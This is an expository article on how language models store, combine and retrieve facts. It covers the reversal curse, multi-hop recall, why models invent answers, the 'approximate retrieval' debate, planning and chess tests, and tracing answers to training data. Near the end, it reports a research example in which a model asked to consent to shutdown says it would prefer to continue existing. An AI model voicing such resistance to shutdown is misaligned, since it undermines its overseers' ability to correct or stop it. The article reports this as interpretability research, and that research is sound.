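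Allen-Zhu and Li explained the difference by examining which words the models linked to each fact. If a biography always has the same wording, a model can predict the birthplace from all the words before it, and the person's name alone isn't enough to retrieve it. When the wording varies, only the name stays the same, so the model learns to link the birthplace to the name. A search engine could find the biography by name after indexing it once.

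Nvidia has applied this finding, according to a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025). The company's Nemotron-CC, a large collection of web text, includes passages rewritten by a language model. Nvidia reports that models trained on it scored 3 and 7 points higher on a set of standard tests than models trained on two other filtered collections that hadn't been rewritten. The three collections were also filtered differently, so rewriting may not account for the whole gain.

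The next part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) tested how well models could use facts they had learned to recall. Models that could give someone's date of birth failed at questions as simple as whether the month was even or odd, unless they wrote the month down first. Given a set of details about a person, they could almost never name the person.

### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) came across the problem with working backwards at the same time and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could then complete the sentence from the name, but when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", they were no more likely to produce "Daphne Barrington" than a random name. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could name Tom Cruise's mother,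 Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually failed to name her famous son when given her name. Models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts stored in the parameters.

The cause is that a model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. A sentence beginning "Daphne Barrington is the director of" trains it to produce the film's title after her name, but not her name after the title. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer, in which the parameters that would have to store the reverse fact stay at exactly zero.

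Training on more ordinary text doesn't solve the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that most names are rare, so even a model trained on the whole internet would see many facts in only one order. Their remedy was to train on each text twice, the second time with the words reversed but the names kept intact. Changing what the model has to predict also helps. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model whose original training included filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Meta's Llama scored zero.

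These remedies may only store the fact a second time. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of gap-filling training on four tests of reversal. Both kinds worked only because they made the models predict the original subject, here Daphne Barrington, at some point in training. The models' internal representations looked like two separate entries, one for each direction, with little sign of a single fact that the model could use either way.

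This fits poorly with the view that language models store relations, since anyone who understands that Barrington directed the film can answer both questions. It also fits poorly with the comparison to a search engine, since a search engine with one page about Barrington would find it by her name or the film's.

### Chaining two facts

The best evidence that models store relations comes from questions that need two facts at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorized the ending from a similar sentence in training, or it might combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

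Lindsey's team, at Anthropic, built a second model that imitates the first but replaces its feed-forward steps with 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They found features for Dallas, for Texas and for capitals, and traced which ones influenced which. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect these changes if the model had only stored "Austin" as the ending of the sentence.

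The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well. They chose to present this example from among their successes. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In November 2026, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, repeated the experiment with many more cities on Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, a model that anyone can download. They used 46 American cities and 51 from the rest of the world, for which the question asks about the country instead of the state. Gemma answered only 25 of the American questions and 30 of the others correctly. In most of its mistakes, it either stopped halfway, giving "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich, or repeated the city. A model that had stored whole answers wouldn't particularly be expected to stop at the state or country.

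For the questions that Gemma got right, the researchers replaced the state or country in the model's representation of the city's name with another. The answer changed to the capital of the new state or country in 92% of American cases and 98% of cases elsewhere. Random changes of the same size never had this effect. Replacing the city worked less often, in 65% and 85% of cases respectively, so the model seems to depend on the state or country more than on the city.

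One of their measurements suggests that the model may not always work in two steps. For American cities, the state usually became readable at the end of the question a few layers before the capital, as expected if the model works in two steps. For 77% of the other cities, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier, which looks like a memorised link from city to capital. But such a link would not easily explain why replacing the country changed the answer 98% of the time. The model may have both a two-step route and a direct one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

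*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) argues, from models trained on such questions, that a model can have both facts and still fail to combine them. In one of these models, the linking item (Texas in the Dallas example) became available by layer 5, and the second step began after that. A likely difficulty is that the layers run once, in order. If the parameters linking Texas to Austin are in layers the model has already passed when it gets to Texas, it can't go back and use them.

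Combining facts in this way can be hard even when the facts are in the prompt. In one of Allen-Zhu's tests, the prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to give the birth year of one of the others without writing anything first. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained only on web text, were right about half the time, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The task is much easier for a model that writes out the intermediate step.

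In July 2026 Anthropic described a small set of internal patterns in its Claude models that stand for words the model could say but hasn't. These patterns would make it easier to combine facts. Once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more complex abilities. Recalling one fact and combining several therefore seem to depend on partly different mechanisms.

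### Why models invent answers

An index returns nothing when it has nothing on a subject, but a language model always produces a next token, so it can give an answer that has no basis. There are two main explanations for why models do this.

One explanation, from Chiang, is that invented answers are compression artefacts, produced when the model had too little space to keep the right answer and filled the gap with something similar. If so, a larger model or more repetition of the fact in the training data should help.

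The other explanation is statistical, and it would apply even to a model with unlimited space and error-free training text. Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala set it out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from anything else.

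Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. If one of the 1,000 is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 give no hint of the date. The next statement from the same source, which the model hasn't seen, has roughly the same chance of being about someone new. The share of facts seen exactly once therefore estimates the share not seen at all. For those people, the model can only guess among 365 dates, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If it always answers, it should get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

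Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things really happen. Training on prediction pushes a model toward calibration. If a fifth of real birthday statements are about people who weren't in the training text, a calibrated model has to produce such statements about a fifth of the time, and nearly all of them will be false. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result in general form, with the rate of invention roughly equal to the probability of meeting a fact missing from the training text.

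A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. Models often don't do this, and Kalai's 2025 paper blames the way developers test them. Most tests give no points for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average.

Kalai and Vempala note that the statistical argument doesn't explain errors about facts that usually appear many times, such as the titles of published papers, or facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people.

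The researchers traced this to a mechanism that decides whether the model answers at all. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model assigned Batkin a sport, in one case chess. Karpathy's name activated some of these features even though the model had no title to give, so it made a plausible guess. The researchers needed strong interventions to get these effects, which suggests that they found only part of the mechanism. Still, the experiments show that recognising a subject and having the answer are separate in the model, and that a mismatch between them can lead to an invented answer.

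### Using a model as a search engine

Some researchers have tried to use a language model as a search engine. In *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023) prompted models to give the web address of a page that would answer a question. Earlier systems of this kind needed special training on a collection of documents, and the amount of training needed rose sharply with the size of the collection. Ziems, Yu and colleagues gave the models only a few examples of questions paired with addresses. Nearly 90% of the documents at the generated addresses contained the right answer, and the method beat existing retrieval systems on three sets of questions.

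Writing the address of a web page that answers a question is the closest a language model comes to having an index, but the model may not need to store a list of addresses to do it. Many addresses contain the name of their subject, as Wikipedia's do, so a model that can work out what a question is about can often write the address by following the pattern. The page need not be one the model learned the answer from, and its text still has to come from the web.

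*SSRL* (2025), short for self-search reinforcement learning, also leaves out the web. Developers often train models to use a search engine by rewarding them for right answers, which takes many searches and gets expensive. In SSRL, the model writes a search request and then writes the results itself, from its parameters, before it continues towards an answer. The training rewards right answers and keeping to this format. The researchers had first found, by sampling many attempts at each question, that models could often produce answers they missed on a single try. After this training, models were better at using what they had stored, and they could switch to a real search engine without further training.

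Repeated attempts can help a language model, whereas an ordinary search engine returns the same pages for the same query on the same index. Rewording a request changes where the model's calculation starts, so it can produce a fact that it missed the first time. For the same reason, a model that can name a director's films but not a film's director could search for the answer by listing likely directors and checking each one's films.

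## Why do some researchers say that language models only retrieve?

A language model produces a fact by adding up hundreds of partial matches in its parameters, and some researchers regard this as a loose kind of lookup. They accept that the parameters hold few exact copies of the training text. But they claim that a model continues a prompt with the sort of text that followed similar passages in training, and that this explains its successes without assuming that it reasons or plans.

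### Approximate retrieval

The phrase "universal approximate retrieval" comes from *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), a revised version of a column in *Communications of the ACM*. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, studies automated planning, in which a program works out a series of actions that leads to a goal. He describes language models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting. To continue "once upon a", a four-gram model finds every place in its training text where those three words occur together and counts which words came next. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, predicted each token from about 3,000 earlier ones, so Kambhampati calls it roughly a 3,001-gram model.

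Kambhampati calls the retrieval approximate because a language model, unlike a database, may mix pieces of several texts as it writes. He thinks this explains both the model's creativity and its false statements, since a system that has trouble repeating a text exactly will produce variations on it.

Planning and logical inference often require a search that gets much longer as the problem gets harder. Kambhampati finds nothing in the training or use of language models that would equip them to do this search. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, point out that an ordinary language model does no more work per token on a hard problem than on an easy one, so the time it takes depends only on the length of its answer.

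If language models only retrieve, their right answers to hard problems must come from something other than reasoning. Kambhampati compares them to answers to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" When interviewers first asked it, the answer may have shown how a candidate thinks. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has read more of those than any candidate. He also suspects that users help the model. If someone who knows the right answer keeps prompting until the model gives it, the model only has to guess. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was similarly responding to cues from people who knew the answer.

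Kambhampati still thinks language models are useful for planning, as a source of ideas. He proposes that a model suggest a plan and a separate program check it, sending back any errors until a plan passes. This is a search over possible plans in which the model supplies the guesses.

The comparison with n-gram models leaves out the hardest part, which is handling prompts that aren't in the training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 3,000-token passages has about 14,000 digits, so almost every long prompt is new and a table of counts would have no entry for it. A model must somehow treat a new prompt like texts that differ from it, and any account of language models as retrieval has to explain how.

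### Smoothing over similar texts

The statistician Cosma Shalizi calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). On his account, training fits the model to the probabilities of word sequences in the training text. A prompt narrows these to the sequences that begin with it, and the answer is a random draw from what might follow. Where the training text has no examples of a prompt, the model uses examples of similar prompts, which statisticians call smoothing.

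Suppose an estate agent wants to estimate the rent of a 70-square-metre flat and has records of three others: one of 60 square metres at €900 a month, one of 80 at €1,100 and one of 200 at €3,000. A kernel smoother, a standard statistical method, takes a weighted average:

estimate(*x*) = Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ / Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

Here *x* is the new flat's size, *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the size and rent of each recorded flat, and *K* is a weight that grows with the similarity of *x* and *x*ᵢ. If the weights are 1, 1 and 0, the estimate is €1,000, although no recorded flat has the new flat's size or that rent.

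The attention step in a language model has the same form. It gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the weights depend on how well they match. Shalizi says that this determines when the model treats different-looking contexts as similar, and which differences it ignores. The model can then respond sensibly to a prompt it has never seen, for which a table would have no entry. Ignoring differences also makes the model lossy.

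The formula is the same in both cases, but the estate agent averages over stored records, while attention averages over the tokens in the current prompt. The model can no longer consult its training texts, and whatever it learned by comparing them is now in its parameters. The parameters could hold a blend of similar texts or a procedure for working out the answer, and we can't tell which from the attention formula.

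### Libraries, markets and models

Shalizi also co-wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which classes the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, usually in simplified form. A market price, for example, condenses information about supply and demand into one number that buyers can act on without knowing how the product was made. Farrell's group likewise calls large models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, and says the models can reorganise what they hold in ways that a library catalogue can't.

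On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers whose ratings trained the model. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) develop this idea in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that researchers with access to a model and its training text can trace its output back to particular authors, and that users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine. They call it a "category error" to believe that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own, though they grant that the models' text can loosely approximate human reasoning.

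Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. They argue that large models only sample and generate text and images, and have no conception of truth or falsity. They don't rule out an artificial system with the abilities they describe in people and animals, but they say that making current models larger won't produce one. They also make the testable prediction that models will be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, because training aims to match the data on average.

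Shalizi takes the contrast between intellect and intelligence from *The House of Intellect* (1959) by the historian Jacques Barzun. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with its owner. Intellect is intelligence that a community has stored as habits, symbols and chains of reasoning, so that others can use it without repeating the original effort. One of his examples is the alphabet. Inventing it took many acts of intelligence, but millions who could never have invented it have learned it, while Charlemagne, an intelligent man, never did. Shalizi argues that language models have learned nearly all the formulas, templates and stereotypes of written culture, so they offer intellect rather than creative intelligence. He doesn't mean this as an insult, since scientists also write to a formula, which helps readers find what they need.

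### Rules made of word sequences

If language models are a kind of n-gram model, simple counts of word sequences should predict what they write. Nguyen (2024) tested this in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, using a transformer with 160 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Nguyen's rules look at up to the last seven tokens, and for each one a rule either requires the same token, accepts any token in its place or leaves it out. In one story, "Roxy loved to" was followed by "climb", but the model predicted "play". A rule that looked for a full stop, any one word and then "loved to" also predicted "play", because that word most often followed this pattern in the training stories.

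Nguyen compared the model's predictions on 100 unseen stories with 378 such rules. The model's first choice matched that of the closest rule for 78% of tokens, but it was the correct token for only 69.6%.

However, Nguyen picked the closest rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction, and with 378 rules to choose from, one will often agree with the model. A method that chooses its rule in advance, using the longest recent passage that also occurs in the training text, matched the model only 56.6% of the time. Nguyen stresses that the rules describe the model's predictions but don't explain them. During training, the model's predictions first became more like those of the shortest rules, then moved away from them as the model used more of the preceding text. Nguyen adds that current models, which can write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request, clearly go well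 beyond such rules.

### Planning puzzles with the names changed

Kambhampati's group devised a more direct test. If a model solves planning problems by recalling similar ones, renaming the objects and actions should make those similar problems harder to find, even though the solution stays the same.

The best-known of these problems is Blocksworld. A player has to turn one arrangement of blocks into another, moving one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it. If C is on A and the goal is to have A on B, the player puts C on the table, then picks up A and stacks it on B. A version called Mystery Blocksworld gives the same actions unrelated names, so picking up a block might be called "attack". This doesn't affect classical planners, which search systematically through possible actions, because they never use the meanings of the names.

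The first results supported Kambhampati. Valmeekam and colleagues gave ten ordinary language models 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6% of them, but every model solved less than 5% of the disguised versions. When the researchers told GPT-4 what the disguised names stood for, it still solved only 10%. The models' training data included a great deal about stacking blocks, but they could hardly use any of it when the names changed.

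The same paper, from September 2024, reports that the first exception was o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had just released. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. On larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%, even with the ordinary names. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this only 27% of the time. It was also slow and expensive. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem, in about a quarter of a second each.

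Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that earlier models were approximate retrievers, but that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up study, adds that o1, unlike the earlier models, can vary how much computing it does depending on the question.

The newest scores are much higher, even though the problems are much harder. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a study they have since updated with 2026 models. The tasks included Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a validation program. Then they repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names.

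| System | Tasks solved, out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition, and nearly as many of the disguised ones.

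Recognising the puzzles despite the disguise explains little of the model's success. Corrêa and colleagues read its intermediate work and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight kinds from their structure, among them Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never identified the other four. When random names replaced the ordinary ones, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 for the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 for the kinds it didn't. It also wrote much more intermediate work on the disguised tasks.

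*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that some models can solve problems with disguised names. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems and 96.8% of ordinary delivery problems. GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, but it solved even fewer of a set of warehouse problems with ordinary names (21.3%), so the disguise can't be the main reason for its low score. These figures are less reliable than those of Corrêa and colleagues, because another language model judged whether each plan was right.

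Familiar names still help language models plan. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld problems and checked a language model's plans by simulating them. The success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with none of them. This shows that the model was using the meanings of words, which a classical planner never does. But it still solved many of the problems without that help, and a person might well make more mistakes too if every word in a puzzle were nonsense.

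### Unfamiliar chess positions

Outsiders can rarely check what a model has seen in training, but in chess they can make a good guess. Thousands of people have played and discussed the common openings, while a board with the pieces scattered at random has almost certainly never come up. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to build three sets of 500 positions:

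- Familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of over 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Nearby positions come from ten random legal moves by each side from the usual start, and don't appear in the database.
- Random positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. The rules allow them, but they look like nothing in real play.

The researchers gave each model the position as a line of letters and numbers and asked for the best move. The chess program Stockfish measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped this loss at 1,000 and counted an illegal move as 1,000.

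GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 11.72 hundredths of a pawn per move on familiar chess positions, which is the level of an advanced human player. On random positions it lost an average of 298.81 hundredths per move, about the value of a knight or bishop. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only at their lowest reasoning settings, where the decline was even steeper.

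| Model and setting | Average loss: familiar, nearby, random | Illegal moves: familiar, nearby, random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 11.72, about 72, 298.81 | under 1%, 0%, about 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 14.0, 207.2, 728.6 | 0.2%, 8.2%, 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 34.8, 434.1, 829.7 | 2.2%, 17.0%, 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues think the illegal moves are their best evidence. An unfamiliar position may well be harder to play, but the rules don't change, so a player who knows them should still make legal moves, even if they take longer. The researchers conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns and can't apply the rules reliably when those patterns are missing.

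Data in the paper's own appendix suggests a narrower explanation. In 54% of the random positions, the player to move was in check, meaning the king was under attack and the player had to respond at once, compared with only 0.4% of the familiar positions. When GPT-5 with moderate reasoning was in check on a random board, it made an illegal move 21.9% of the time. When it wasn't, the rate was 0.9%, or about two positions in 230. Most of its illegal moves on random boards therefore came from missing a check or responding to it wrongly. Weaker models did get worse on less familiar boards even when they weren't in check. Without a check, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made illegal moves in 32.7% of nearby positions and 51.7% of random ones.

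The figures for Claude also depend on how the researchers scored the answers. They asked for a fixed format with no text before it and cut off Claude's answers at 1,024 tokens. On 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude began by working through the position in ordinary text and reached the limit before finishing. The researchers counted any answer without a legal move as illegal. Leaving out the cut-off answers lowers Claude's illegal-move rate on random positions from 72.0% to 54.3%, which is still high, though the remaining positions may have been easier.

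Random positions also seem to be harder for any player. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss rose about fourteenfold, from 3.91 on the easiest of the three sets to 53.73 on the hardest. GPT-5's rose about twenty-five-fold. Because of the games Leela trained on, scattered pieces may have been as unfamiliar to it as to the language models, so we can't tell from its results whether the positions are harder in themselves or only less familiar.

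Nobody has tested people on these 500 random boards. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which human players made errors less than 1% of the time when letters replaced the usual chess symbols, but those players could see the board, while the language models had to reconstruct the position from a line of text. The study didn't test whether describing the board differently would help the models.

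GPT-5 did much better on random positions when it reasoned more. When the researchers rescored the moves using a second notation that the models had also supplied, GPT-5's loss on these positions was 838 with minimal reasoning and 287 with moderate reasoning. The penalty for illegal moves accounted for 124 of the 287. On legal moves alone, the loss fell from 537, no better than choosing legal moves at random, to 186. GPT-5 also wrote about five times as many tokens for a random position as for a familiar one.

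Pleiss and colleagues instead suggest that written reasoning mainly helps a model to use what it has memorised, because each extra thousand tokens brought a smaller relative gain on random positions. But the total relative gain was similar, at 65% on random positions and 77% on familiar ones. A model that retrieved its moves would gain little from thinking longer about a board unlike any it has seen. The study doesn't show how well Gemini or Claude would do with full reasoning, and developers have since released stronger versions of all three.

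A high score on ordinary chess puzzles doesn't by itself show that a language model reasons or understands the game, because a model can get one by learning puzzle patterns. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a language model with only 25 million parameters, on about 13 million chess positions paired with their best moves. KinGPT can only solve chess puzzles, and it found the right first move 70.3% of the time across twenty kinds of puzzle. A chess-trained model with 4 billion parameters, from *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), had scored 53.6% on a different sample of the same kinds. General reasoning models can score higher, and GPT-5 scored between 68% and 100% on fourteen kinds of puzzle in that study.

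The patterns KinGPT learns also depend heavily on its training data. Tang trained another version on about 55,000 positions from games between chess programs, and it found the right move in only 2.2% of checkmate puzzles and made legal moves 28.3% of the time. But Tang had removed the test positions from KinGPT's training data, so KinGPT was not repeating stored answers. It had learned something general about checkmates and other tactics, within a very narrow field.

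Tang also tried Kambhampati's proposal to pair a model with a checking program. RedPajama, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, found the right move in 1.2% of positions from checkmate puzzles. With up to ten attempts and a program that rejected bad moves and listed the legal ones, it found the right move in 21.2%.

### What the claim rules out

The claim that language models only retrieve is useful if it implies something they can't do. Kambhampati's version implied that models would fail when researchers removed the familiar names from a test, and in 2023 and 2024 ordinary models did fail. The best reasoning models now pass the same test, so the claim isn't true of all language models. It may still fairly describe some models when they have to answer immediately, such as those that chose legal chess moves no better than at random.

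Smoothing, or averaging over similar cases, also has limits. It works when similar cases have similar answers, as with the rents of flats, but fails when a small change to the question changes the answer completely. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning move into a blunder. Song and Ye trained their tiny networks on clock arithmetic, where division problems with neighbouring numbers have widely scattered answers. The networks still got nearly all the unseen problems right.

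Someone who thinks language models only retrieve could reply that these networks had learned a better measure of similarity, one that groups problems with the same answer. But by that standard a pocket calculator also retrieves, since it treats 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 as similar. If any system that answers new questions correctly counts as retrieving, the claim that language models only retrieve gives no information about what they can do.

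Kambhampati's argument about extra training has the same problem. He writes that if training a model on planning problems made it better at planning, this would only turn planning into a form of memory-based retrieval. By that reasoning, KinGPT retrieves the answers to puzzles it has never seen. Kambhampati also says that to do more than retrieve, a system must be able to establish from first principles that its guess is right. This standard is clearer, and the new mathematical proofs that AI systems have found test it better than chess puzzles do.

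Shalizi's argument starts from the fact that training pushes a model to reproduce the probabilities of its training text. But that training can produce procedures, such as addition, as well as blends of that text. Reasoning models also get further training that rewards right answers, whether or not people usually write them. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that developers can train a model towards a different distribution from that of its training text. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk given a year later, Shalizi (2026) described generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis". Synthesis could include much of what critics of the retrieval view have in mind.

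The comparison with libraries and markets doesn't depend on any of this. A system could reason well and still have no goals of its own, and everything it knows could still come from other people. Shalizi's favourite story is an example. In January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to try out Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems, but their computer hadn't arrived. They gave Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students a card each, with instructions for one part of the program. Simon recalled that this human computer proved the theorems it was given. Shalizi tells the story to show how hard it can be to distinguish a social organisation from an information-processing system. But proving theorems is reasoning by most definitions, even though no member of the group had to understand the proof.

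Barzun's distinction is also harder to apply when the store of intellect can combine its own contents. The alphabet can't write a sentence, so the intelligence has to come from the writer. But when someone gives Gemini a planning puzzle made of random strings and it returns a valid plan, the person has supplied only the puzzle. Shalizi could reply that the method came from the training text. For Blocksworld that is probably true, since Gemini often follows the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and building the goal from there. Gemini still had to work out how the strategy applied to blocks and actions whose names it had never seen.

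## Can a model's answer be traced to the text it learned from?

Researchers who have a model's training text can find passages that probably contributed to an answer. Some methods search the training text for the model's own words, and others estimate how much each training document changed the answer. These methods miss many passages and often disagree, but the results can still help test the claim that language models only retrieve. If a model retrieves its answers, they should depend mostly on training texts that contain them, but if it has learned a procedure, they should depend on texts that show the procedure, whatever numbers or names those texts use.

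### Searching the training text for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo language models. In April 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo answer that appear word for word in that text. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

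The tool is fast because it searches an index built in advance, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. To trace an answer, the tool starts at each token in turn and finds where the rest of the answer would fit in this list. One of the entries on either side of that place has the longest match, so the tool needs only one lookup per token. It drops matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps those least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens. Then it fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well their words fit the question and answer.

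When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found documents with the same words. It matched "I'm going on an adventure", from a story OLMo wrote in the style of Tolkien, to hobbit fan fiction. When OLMo solved a competition maths problem, it calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found the same line of working in text from the last stage of OLMo's training.

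Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A model that can calculate would write the line about 210 without having seen it. A tool that needs identical words also misses paraphrases. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers changed the names inside code snippets and searched for the originals. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another tool at ranking the true source, because each changed name broke the match. For the same reason, OLMoTrace would miss a text that teaches a procedure with different numbers.

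### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s, deal with cause more directly. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. Retraining the model with the document weighted differently would settle the matter, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. The estimate uses the finished model instead:

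influence(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *z* is the document and *θ* is the model's parameters. *L* is the training loss on the document, which is low when the model predicts it well, and *f* is the logarithm of the answer's probability. ∇ gives a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast a quantity changes as that parameter increases. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how the slopes of the loss on the whole training text change as the parameters change.

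Ideally, training ends where the slopes for the whole training text are all zero. Giving the document a little extra weight *ε* adds *ε*∇*L* to those slopes, and the parameters have to move by −*εH*⁻¹∇*L* to bring them back to zero. Multiplying this move by ∇*f* gives the change in the answer's probability.

Suppose a model had only one parameter, with *H* = 4, a slope of −2 for the document and a slope of 3 for the answer. The influence would be −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Giving the document an extra weight of 0.01 would raise the parameter by 0.005 and the logarithm of the answer's probability by 0.015, making the answer about 1.5% more likely.

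In a real model, *H* has an entry for every pair of parameters. For 7 billion parameters that is 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute or store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its part of *H* with a combination of much smaller tables. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they included only the parameters in the feed-forward steps. They still had to compute slopes for each document they considered, so they covered only a fraction of the training text.

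The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the parameters. In practice, developers stop training earlier, and many settings would work about equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the result as an estimate for a model that stays close to its present state, and expect it to miss large reorganisations during training.

In one test answer, an AI assistant asked to consent to being shut down replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages were about bishops in colonial America and a government in trouble, and shared little with the answer except words such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and another about a man dying of thirst in a desert. For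 larger models, the most influential texts generally had ideas related to the answer rather than the same words.

Influence was also spread over many passages, so typical answers did not come from memorising a handful of them. A passage had almost no influence if it gave the key phrases in the opposite order from the question and answer. This fits the reversal curse, in which models that learn a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other.

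### Facts and worked solutions

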